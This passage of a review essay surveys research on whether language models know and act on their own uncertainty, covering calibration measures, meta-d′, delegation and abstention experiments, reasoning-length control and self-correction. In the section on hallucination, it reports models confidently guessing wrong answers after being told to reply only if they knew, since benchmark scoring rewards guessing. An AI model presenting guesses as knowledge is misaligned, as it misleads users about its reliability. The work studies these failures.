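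Of these engineering methods, learned halting comes closest to Nelson and Narens's loop, because a signal computed from the network's own state determines how long the network keeps computing. The meaning of that signal is less clear. Training rewards the halting unit for stopping when more computation isn't worthwhile, not for judging whether the current answer is right, so the unit may stop because a problem is solved or because it is hopeless. The unit could also rely on a surface feature that correlates with difficulty, such as the length of the input, much as the dolphin may have relied on pitch. It would then stop too early on short but hard problems, and nothing would indicate the error.

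A language model that writes out its reasoning makes a similar choice when it outputs the token that ends that reasoning. If its training rewards correct answers and penalises length, the model may stop early either because it has solved the problem or because further work is unlikely to help.

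## Tests of whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy

A language model has no built-in comparator like the one in the betting networks, so researchers test its self-assessment from outside. They measure its confidence in each of many answers, grade the answers, and check how well the confidence matches the grades. Confidence can match accuracy in two ways, and a model can do well on one and very badly on the other.

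### Calibration and sensitivity

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A gives 70% confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the three errors. Model B gives 99% on its seven right answers and 90% on its three wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, but anyone who noticed that its wrong answers have lower confidence could pick them out.

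Expected calibration error, which Guo and colleagues used for image classifiers, measures the first property. It averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers, weighting each group by its size. Model A has a single group with no gap, so its error is 0. Model B has one group of seven answers with a gap of 0.01 and another of three with a gap of 0.90, so its error is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90, or about 0.28. The error depends on how the answers are grouped. If all ten of Model B's answers go into one group, it falls to 0.26.

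The usual measure of sensitivity is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each confidence threshold, the curve plots the share of right answers above the threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. All of Model A's pairs of right and wrong answers are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. Model B ranks all 21 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1. If one of its wrong answers had also received 99%, that answer would tie with all seven right ones and the AUROC would be 17.5/21, or 0.83.

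AUROC is a better measure of self-monitoring than calibration is, because people outside the model can repair its calibration. Relabelling Model B's 99% as 100% and its 90% as 0% would make it perfectly calibrated, but no relabelling could make Model A's confidence useful. Some researchers report the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). This score combines calibration with the property AUROC measures. Model A does slightly better on it, with 0.21 against Model B's 0.24 (lower is better).

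### Correcting for accuracy

AUROC can rise because a model has become better at the task, even if the model is no better at judging its answers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, explains why.

Take a task with two possible answers, such as telling positive sentences from negative ones. The theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence, and that the model answers "positive" when the evidence exceeds a cutoff. The evidence from positive sentences follows a bell curve, and so does the evidence from negative sentences, but with a lower average. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ (d-prime). It measures how well the model does the task. Researchers compute it as

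d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, F is the share of negative sentences that it wrongly labels positive, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. If H is 84% and F is 16%, the two z values are about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2.

Suppose the model bases its confidence on how far the evidence lies from the cutoff, which is the best it can do with this evidence. If the two curves are far apart, most right answers lie far from the cutoff and most errors lie close to it, so confidence separates them easily. If the curves overlap heavily, right and wrong answers both lie close to the cutoff. With the cutoff halfway between the curves, a d′ of 1 gives 69% right answers and an AUROC of about 0.66, while a d′ of 3 gives 93% and about 0.90. Both models use their evidence perfectly, so the difference in AUROC comes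 entirely from the task.

Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Because the two measures share the same units, researchers can divide meta-d′ by d′. A ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the information behind the answer, and a lower ratio means that some of it was lost. According to Liu and colleagues, a ratio above 1 indicates that confidence draws on information that didn't drive the answer, which might happen if a model processes the question a second time. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) recommends the ratio for language models but notes that recent studies have challenged the assumption that it is fully independent of accuracy.

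### Where the confidence figure comes from

For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability the network gives to each option's letter. For a free-form answer, they often average the log-probabilities of its tokens, which is less reliable because the same answer can be worded in several ways.

Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that the counting method resembles Koriat's theory that people feel certain when the candidate answers that come to mind are consistent. A fourth method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Because the probe is trained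 on graded answers, it may learn patterns in the model's accuracy that the model itself could not use.

Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities consistently separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does. Stated percentages also bunch together. Dai (2026) applied meta-d′ to different confidence scales in *Rescaling confidence*. Cacioli (2026) reports in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that Dai found more than 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers.

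*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared how well token probabilities and stated confidence predicted correctness in four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and from 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. On one set, Gemma 4 stated a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence usually predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by up to 0.26 in AUROC. After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for, the remainder still predicted the choice but barely predicted correctness.

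A stated percentage may mostly measure how likely the model is to stick to its answer. That could help predict the model's behaviour, but a user who takes "90% sure" to mean that nine in ten such answers are right would be misreading it.

### Two measures from 2022

Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest base models were well calibrated. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, which suggests the models were better at weighing options against each other than at judging each one alone. An assistant that Anthropic post-trained from these models looked badly calibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this.

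Kadavath and colleagues then showed each model, in a new prompt, a question and an answer it had written, and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "true". Without examples in the prompt, most values were close to 50%. Examples improved calibration, and showing the model five of its own answers to the same question also helped on short-answer tasks. The largest model's answers were far more likely than average to be right when their P(True) was above 50%.

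However, P(True) doesn't require much self-knowledge. Whether an answer is correct depends on facts about the world, and a different model could take the same test with the same prompt. Kadavath and colleagues note that the models had no explicit way to distinguish their own answers from text someone else had supplied.

Kadavath and colleagues also measured P(IK), the probability of "I know", which a model predicts before it has produced any answer. They had a model answer each training question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They added a small output unit to the model and trained the whole network to predict these labels.

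After training on trivia alone, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. The AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on completing stories. Adding those tasks to the training raised it to 0.88 for Python functions and 0.85 for stories. On tasks outside the training, P(IK) was often poorly calibrated, and usually too low.

One example suggests that P(IK) depends on information in the prompt, not just on how rare the names in the question are. P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013. It rose to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues added a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, even though the training questions had come without source texts. But a person who read the same prompt would also become more confident that the model could answer.

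### Results with signal detection theory

Servajean and Servajean applied the ratio to three models from 2025. In three separate tasks, each model judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, came from speech or writing, or was missing a "the". The model also rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The first task used 20,000 sentences, and the others used 10,000 each.

| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | Ratio | AUROC |
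|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
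| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

GPT-5's self-judgment, as measured by AUROC, was much worse on speech and writing than on positive and negative sentences. The ratio was nearly the same on both, so the drop in AUROC probably reflects a harder task. The two measures can give opposite rankings. DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

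All nine ratios are below 1, so none of the models used all the available information. But the ratios are still respectable, at 0.65 to 0.90, and the confidence ratings clearly carried information about the answers. The comparison between models is less reliable because GPT-5 ran with reasoning on and DeepSeek with reasoning off. Servajean and Servajean make no claim about whether the models monitor themselves or only imitate people who do.

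Meta-d′ needs a task with two possible answers, so it does not fit an open question such as "When was this organ builder born?" Cacioli argues that researchers who apply it anyway, by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, derive d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness, which forces the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ close to 1. He instead measures what fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once the model's confidence is known. By this measure, Model A would score 0 and Model B would score 1.

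Cacioli tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the average log-probability of each answer's tokens as confidence. On trivia, the scores ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3. Every model scored lowest on science and technology. Raising the sampling temperature made all four models less accurate, but it hardly changed how informative confidence was for three of them. This is some evidence that accuracy and sensitivity are separate properties.

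An earlier version of his paper had reported that the least accurate model had the most informative confidence and the most accurate model had the least informative. This was largely due to a grading error. The automatic grader failed to recognize right answers inside longer sentences, and for one model it missed 53% of the answers that human graders accepted. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and the model fell from first to third in how informative its confidence was. Tests of this kind depend on accurate grading, because marking a right answer wrong makes justified confidence look like overconfidence.

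It's unclear whether larger models are better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation generally improved with size. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, measured this sensitivity by how much more often models withdrew wrong answers than right ones. On the part of the test designed to measure monitoring, sensitivity rose with size among GPT-5.4 models, fell among Qwen models and stayed flat among Gemma models.

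### How models compare with people

Steyvers and Peters conclude that people and language models both tend to be overconfident, and that when they do the same task, their confidence can be about equally good at separating right from wrong answers. Training can improve both. GPT-3.5 was overconfident on multiple-choice questions, but its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78.

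Steyvers and Peters also note that psychologists typically think people form a second-order representation when they judge their confidence, while language models may not form one unless their architecture includes it or a prompt asks for it. Models are also more likely than people to confuse their own beliefs with those of a speaker they are interpreting. Liu and colleagues add that models struggle to adjust their confidence after seeing how they have performed; the same study did not find this in people. Similar AUROC values are therefore weak evidence that people and models use similar mechanisms. Some of the experiments behind the comparison also used fewer than 50 examples.

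The overconfidence may also have different causes. Steyvers and Peters suggest that post-training contributes to it, because the people who rate outputs tend to prefer answers that don't express uncertainty. If so, a model's confident wording might reflect its raters' preferences more than any estimate of its own accuracy.

### Tracking accuracy or consistency

A model that learns to predict its own accuracy could be learning several different things. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to find out which. They tested ten open-weight models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without writing out their reasoning, so the questions mostly tested whether they knew the answer or could compute it directly.

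Yax and colleagues defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability that it gives to the right option. They defined its consistency as

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if it favours the right option and 0.01 if it favours a wrong one.

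They then trained each model to predict its accuracy before answering. They added a small set of trainable weights and a probe that read the activations at the end of the network, and held out whole topics for testing. For example, the models trained on biology, law and nine other academic subjects, and were tested on computer science, history and philosophy. In arithmetic, the training included easy addition and harder multiplication, and the test was easy multiplication.

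Before training, the confidence percentages the models stated had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04). After training, confidence measured with a probe had a correlation of 0.73. Part of the increase is due to this change in measurement rather than to training. The added weights also left the network unable to answer questions, so the trained predictor is a modified copy of the model, used to predict the original's accuracy.

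In medicine, the accuracy predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing, although its true accuracy was lower than that on many questions. In arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with its accuracy (0.99) than with its consistency (0.84).

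Yax and colleagues explain this by how close the test questions were to the training data. Easy multiplication is much like the arithmetic in the training set, while eye medicine is a separate subject from surgery. In support of this explanation, models trained on arithmetic followed consistency when they switched to medicine or academic subjects. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was in meaning from the training questions, the more closely the predictions followed consistency rather than accuracy. The explanation also fits the order of learning, since the models learned to follow consistency early and learned their accuracy on particular training questions only later.

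Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to what an outside observer does. Someone who had seen a model's graded answers could learn that it is bad at long multiplication without access to its activations. The paper describes consistency tracking as first-person metacognition because it uses the model's own distribution over answers and works for any question.

A consistent error goes unnoticed for the same reason. Suppose many websites in the training data copied the same wrong birth year for an organ builder. The model may put nearly all its probability on that year, just as it would on a correct year that appeared as often. Asking again produces the same answer, and a predictor that relies on how concentrated the probabilities are will give high confidence. Graded answers to similar questions could reveal the problem, but only for questions close to the training data.

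Koriat's cue-utilization view implies a similar limit for people. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence about what they saw followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. Written reasoning might sometimes overcome the limit, though. If a model had also learned that the builder finished an organ before the supposed birth year, reasoning could bring out the contradiction. The experiments didn't allow such reasoning, and the models were small by current standards.

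The result may also be trivial, because the network's final activations determine its answer probabilities, and a probe at the end of the network may only pick up how concentrated those probabilities are. Yax and colleagues therefore retrained everything with the probe in the middle of the network. The correlation with accuracy on the test topics fell to 0.55, and the close tracking of accuracy in arithmetic largely disappeared, but the predictions still followed consistency. So the predictor doesn't need the finished output. However, the retraining also changed the layers below the probe, which could have learned to work out the likely answers earlier than the original model does.

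### The question-difficulty explanation

A simpler explanation of many of these results is that confidence reflects how hard a question is in general. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so a network that had learned to recognize hard questions could produce useful confidence estimates without assessing itself.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, measures only a question's general difficulty. They compared two models with the same architecture but different training data, using the trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly (650 for one model and 826 for the other). If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would give each question about the same value. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other got right, at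 46% versus 41% for the first model and 48% versus 41% for the second.

The differences are in the right direction but small. In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained each model to predict the other's record as well as its own. The second model predicted its own record slightly better than the first model did, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.85. Both models predicted the first model's record equally well. P(IK) therefore probably learned mostly about the questions, and only a little that was specific to the model. Even that part could be learned information about which topics the model is good at, since the training labels came from its own graded answers.

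Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, controlled difficulty more directly by giving models that accept images simple visual tasks, such as judging which of two patches has the higher contrast. They could set the strength of the evidence exactly and vary irrelevant details, such as the positions of the patches. They measured confidence as the gap between the model's scores for the two answers.

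Among pictures with nearly the same strength of evidence, answers with a larger gap were more likely to be right. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the contrast task, the strength of the evidence alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.86, the gap alone with 0.91, and the two together with 0.93. The gap therefore contained information about whether a particular answer was right that the experimenters' measure of difficulty, the strength of the evidence, did not.

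Signal detection theory predicts that as the evidence gets stronger, confidence should rise on right answers but fall on wrong ones. A model gets an easy picture wrong only if irrelevant details push its internal evidence past the cutoff, and they usually push it only slightly past, so its confidence is low. If confidence only measured how easy the picture was, it would rise on errors too. Kumaran and colleagues found the predicted pattern for Qwen on the contrast task, where the gap grew with the strength of the evidence on right answers and shrank on wrong ones. In complex visual reasoning, the gap still predicted correctness even after accounting for task difficulty, but this pattern did not appear.

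These results are strong evidence against the simplest difficulty explanation, at least for easy visual judgments. They don't establish second-order monitoring, because the gap between two answer scores is a first-order quantity. Kumaran and colleagues argue only that this gap contains enough information to work out how likely the answer is to be right, not that the network uses it that way. The control also doesn't remove every difference in difficulty. Two pictures with the same contrast can differ in their random details, and the one that misleads Qwen might mislead another model too. To find out, experimenters would have to test whether a second model's confidence on the same pictures predicts Qwen's errors just as well.

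## Tests of whether models act on their uncertainty

A model's confidence can predict whether its answers are correct without affecting what the model does, so researchers test separately whether models act on it. Most of these tests let the model do something other than answer immediately, such as decline, pass the question to someone else or work for longer. The researchers then check whether the model does this on the questions it would get wrong.

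### Passing questions to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the opt-out experiments on animals. In his Delegate Game, a language model and a simulated teammate try to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt first shows which earlier questions the teammate got right and wrong. The version that Ackerman (2026) presented at the ICLR conference uses 50 earlier questions. The model then answers or delegates each new question. It never has to state its confidence, so imitating the way people talk about doubt doesn't improve its score.

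Ackerman tested 17 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other developers. The questions covered graduate-level science and obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. He had already recorded each model's answers to them outside the game, so he knew which questions it tended to get wrong.

A model could do well at this game by delegating questions that look hard, just as the dolphin may have escaped from tones of a certain pitch. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things go together after removing what other factors explain. He controlled for factors including the question's subject, length and share of non-alphabetic characters, and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For some models he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

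After accounting for the other factors, the correlation between having been right before and choosing to answer never exceeded 0.3 for any model on any question set, and few models had a detectable correlation on all four sets. Newer models generally did better. Poor monitoring explains part of the weakness, because the models' token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. To better isolate control from monitoring, Ackerman replaced correctness with the spread of the model's original answer probabilities. The correlation then reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, so its uncertainty still accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in its decisions that the other factors had left unexplained.

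Several models responded to a surface cue in the wrong direction, delegating more often when a question asked for a number although they were better than average at those questions. Others rarely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. OpenAI's models were almost always too inclined to answer themselves, which Ackerman attributes to post-training. A good delegator should also score higher with its teammate than either would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Ackerman concludes that the models have some metacognition, but that it is limited and depends heavily on context.

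There is also a first-order explanation, similar to the one for Hampton's monkeys. If "delegate" always gets 30% of the probability, it will win whenever no answer gets more than 30%, without any process that assesses the answers. Ackerman found that models could still succeed when they had to output only "answer" or "delegate", so this competition can't be the whole explanation. He could not rule out that developers had trained some models on information about which kinds of question they are bad at.

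### Avoiding an answer the model cannot see

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and a message, which may be false, that its previous answer was wrong. The prompt doesn't show that answer, so to avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would normally answer and then choose something else.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different. Ackerman measured how often this happens by sending a neutral message saying that the response had been lost, and counted only the additional changes models made when told they were wrong. If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% after being told it was wrong, the increase is 40 percentage points out of a possible 80, so the score is 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5, and most scored lower.

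A model could also change its answer by picking at random, choosing an implausible option or making its output noisier. Ackerman checked for these strategies in the models that return token probabilities. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more than usual on both sets of multiple-choice questions in a way that these strategies could not explain. They tended to switch to their original second choice. This is evidence that a model can use its own likely answer to control its output. The model may not need to represent that answer as its own, because a process that suppressed whichever option was most likely would have the same effect.

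Models that did well in one game didn't reliably do well in the other, so judging whether one knows an answer and predicting what one would answer are probably different abilities.

### Declining to answer

Delegation also depends on how good the teammate seems. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used a test without a teammate. Four models answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, and the experimenters calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities. They then gave the models the same questions with an option to abstain, and the prompt advised the models to abstain if no answer was clearly correct.

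GPT-4o abstained more often on questions where its original confidence was low. At 77% confidence it abstained about half the time, and a 10-point rise in confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any alternative that Kumaran and colleagues considered. One alternative was the question's difficulty, which they measured by how often GPT-4o answered correctly over 20 runs with the options in different orders. These results are stronger evidence of control than the correlations in the Delegate Game.

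GPT-4o was still inefficient at choosing which questions to answer. It declined 56.6% of them, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. On a separate set of questions, its token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, a model with a signal that good could have reached about 94% by answering the same share of questions but choosing those on which it was most confident. GPT-4o apparently used only a small part of the information it had. The prompt may have contributed, because it included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, when they all had one.

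Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. This fits Kumaran's results on withholding answers. A model's decision to decline may therefore depend partly on the less accurate of the two signals.

The causal evidence comes from Gemma 3 27B alone. Changing its activations along one direction moved its abstention rate between 66.5% and 7.0%. Kumaran and colleagues found this direction by comparing questions the model leaned strongly towards answering with questions on which it came closer to abstaining. The change may therefore have altered the model's general inclination to answer rather than its estimate of whether its answer was right.

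Models also differ in how often they abstain. The four models abstained on between 27% and 82% of questions, and Kumaran and colleagues left out a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4%. Other kinds of decision may follow confidence less closely. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models placed bets inconsistent with their own confidence, and that better-calibrated models were sometimes less consistent than smaller, weaker ones.

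### Deciding how long to reason

A model that writes out its reasoning could respond to doubt by working longer. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 problems involving text, code and images. Each model rated its confidence before it started and again after it answered. The ratings were informative for most models. The AUROC of the second rating was 0.87 for GPT-OSS and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.66 for Gemma 4.

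Cao and colleagues then compared how much each model wrote on the problems where it was least and most confident. They found no consistent pattern. Anthropic's models often wrote less when they were confident, while several open-weight models wrote more.

The paper's title somewhat overstates this result, since a model that acted on its confidence would probably write less when confident. The second rating also comes after the reasoning, so it can't have controlled the length. And working longer isn't always the right response to doubt, because a model may do better to give up on a problem it can't solve. The result does show that the models don't share a policy of putting in more effort where they are less confident.

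As a remedy, Cao and colleagues put the control into a program around the model, which they call a metacognitive harness. The program works as follows:

1. It asks the model how confident it is that it can solve the problem, and forbids it to start working.
2. The model solves the problem and rates its confidence in the answer.
3. A small classifier, trained on the 100 earlier problems, uses the two ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or order another attempt. Each new attempt sees the previous answers and the reasons for doubting them, but not the previous reasoning, which might lead the model into the same mistake.
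4. If there are several attempts, a fresh copy of the model picks the best one without seeing the confidence ratings.

Cao and colleagues tested the harness only on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the one model whose ratings passed all their checks. On 1,859 questions from three benchmarks, the harness raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%. Sonnet averaged 2.4 attempts per question, and the cost rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every question and having a model choose the final answer from them cost $1.42 and reached only 53.7% accuracy. With the harness, accuracy rose most, from 16% to 42%, on the questions where Sonnet was least confident after its first attempt. It fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, on those where Sonnet was most confident.

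It's less clear how much of this gain depends on the confidence ratings. In a smaller test on 100 questions, the full harness scored 47.0%, while a version that retried at random with the same number of attempts scored 45.7%. That difference is too small to be reliable with so few questions. The ratings did help identify when to stop. When the full harness stopped after one attempt, that attempt was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% for random stopping. Sonnet's ratings are therefore useful for avoiding unnecessary attempts, but the test doesn't establish that they improve accuracy. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the model does the monitoring and the program does the control.

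Without a limit on length, reasoning models often continue for too long. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model whose written reasoning is open to inspection. For each mathematics problem, R1 was most accurate within a certain range of reasoning lengths and substantially less accurate above it. It often returned to problem setups it had already tried. Forcing it to stop at a limit considerably reduced computation with little loss of accuracy.

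R1 also struggled to keep to a token limit set in the prompt. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that it can't regulate the length of its own reasoning. The result doesn't show whether R1 can judge that length. It may have no running count of its tokens, which would be a failure of monitoring, or it may have a count that doesn't affect when it stops, which would be a failure of control.

*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) gives an example of a model reaching the right answer after 500 tokens and then writing another 452. Models with more post-training or stronger reasoning, such as Qwen3-8B, were not substantially better at stopping. Some of the additional text may be worthwhile, since a model can reach a right answer before it has good reason to trust it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a clearer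 failure. When a problem is missing information, models identify the gap early but go on speculating about what the user meant instead of pointing out the gap and stopping.

### Correcting an answer without outside feedback

A failed test is evidence that a program contains an error. Without such feedback, the model has to detect the error itself and then correct it. Revision can also do harm, because the model may mistake a right answer for an error and replace it with a wrong one.

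Cao and colleagues' comparisons include Self-Refine, in which Sonnet 4.6 criticised its own solution and revised it if it might be wrong. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 52.4%. At least one of the model's versions was right on 56.6% of the questions. Revision therefore apparently corrected a wrong first answer on about 8% of questions, but on about 4% the final answer was wrong although an earlier version had been right.

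The improvement may come more from the additional work than from detecting errors. In another comparison, a program added a cue such as "Wait" when Sonnet finished early, so that it kept reasoning. This raised accuracy to 51.5%, although the cue contained no information about whether the answer was wrong. However, this method cost $0.67 per question, compared with $0.45 for Self-Refine, so self-criticism may have directed the additional work better.

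Models can learn to check their work without examples of checking. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format, and the model began to reconsider what it had written. Marjanović and colleagues associate this behaviour with phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively". But such training could teach a network to recheck whenever rechecking usually helps, whether or not it has detected an error. Marjanović and colleagues also found that R1's repeated checks could lack variety, and a check that repeats the original reasoning is likely to repeat its mistakes.

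Prompts can improve self-correction in small models. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) prompted Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models to plan, monitor and evaluate their work, and report three times as many successful self-corrections. This shows that the models can follow a checking routine when prompted, but not that they would start one themselves when they needed it. Revision can also make right answers wrong, and these errors have to be weighed against the successful corrections. High confidence in an answer doesn't always prevent them. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* describes models that changed answers they had high confidence in and kept answers they had little confidence in.

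### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The variation suggests that its probabilities were spread over many dates, but it guessed every time.

Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to both stages of training. Base models make errors because some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely in the training data to be learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, for example, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could in principle teach the model to decline these questions, but the researchers argue that it often doesn't, because developers optimise models for tests on which guessing is the best strategy.

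Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a score. A random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which is higher than the 0 for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer.

They propose that tests should instead announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

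p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) Declining always scores 0, so a model should answer only where the expected score in this table is positive:

| Threshold | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% confidence | At 95% confidence |
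|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

This account fits the tendency of OpenAI's models not to delegate in Ackerman's game. But the habit of guessing can't be very hard to change, since GPT-4o declined to answer more than half of Kumaran and colleagues' questions when prompted to be cautious.

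Kalai and colleagues proposed this scoring for tests and did not train a model on it, so their paper does not show whether such training would improve abstention. The closest evidence here comes from Kumaran and colleagues, who instructed models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the same instruction until the experimenters reworded it.

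The scoring rule also depends on the model's confidence being accurate. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each answer in a group but gets only 60% of them right. At a threshold of 75%, it would follow the rule by answering and lose an average of 0.6 points per question, whereas 80% accuracy would have gained it 0.2. Training on the penalties might correct this overconfidence, but the model might just learn to decline questions about rare names.

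## Comparing a model's self-knowledge with an outside observer's

Researchers test whether a model knows something about itself, or only which questions are hard for models in general, by giving a second model the same evidence about the first and having both predict what the first will do. If the first model has information about itself that the second lacks, it should predict better. Nisbett and Wilson used the same logic when they compared students who had read a passage about a messy crib with students who had only guessed at the passage's effect.

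### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues (2024) asked language models about hypothetical outputs. A typical question quoted a prompt and asked for the second character of the model's reply to it, which the model had to give without writing the reply first. They fine-tuned each model (trained it a little further) on a small set of examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on the same examples. On new prompts, models predicted their own behaviour better than the second model predicted it.

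The first model still predicted its own behaviour well after further training had changed that behaviour, so it had probably learned more than a fixed list of facts. However, the advantage appeared only on simple tasks, and the models failed when they had to predict behaviour that involved a long reply. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) accept the result as evidence of privileged access but point out that it concerns only what a model would output, not why.

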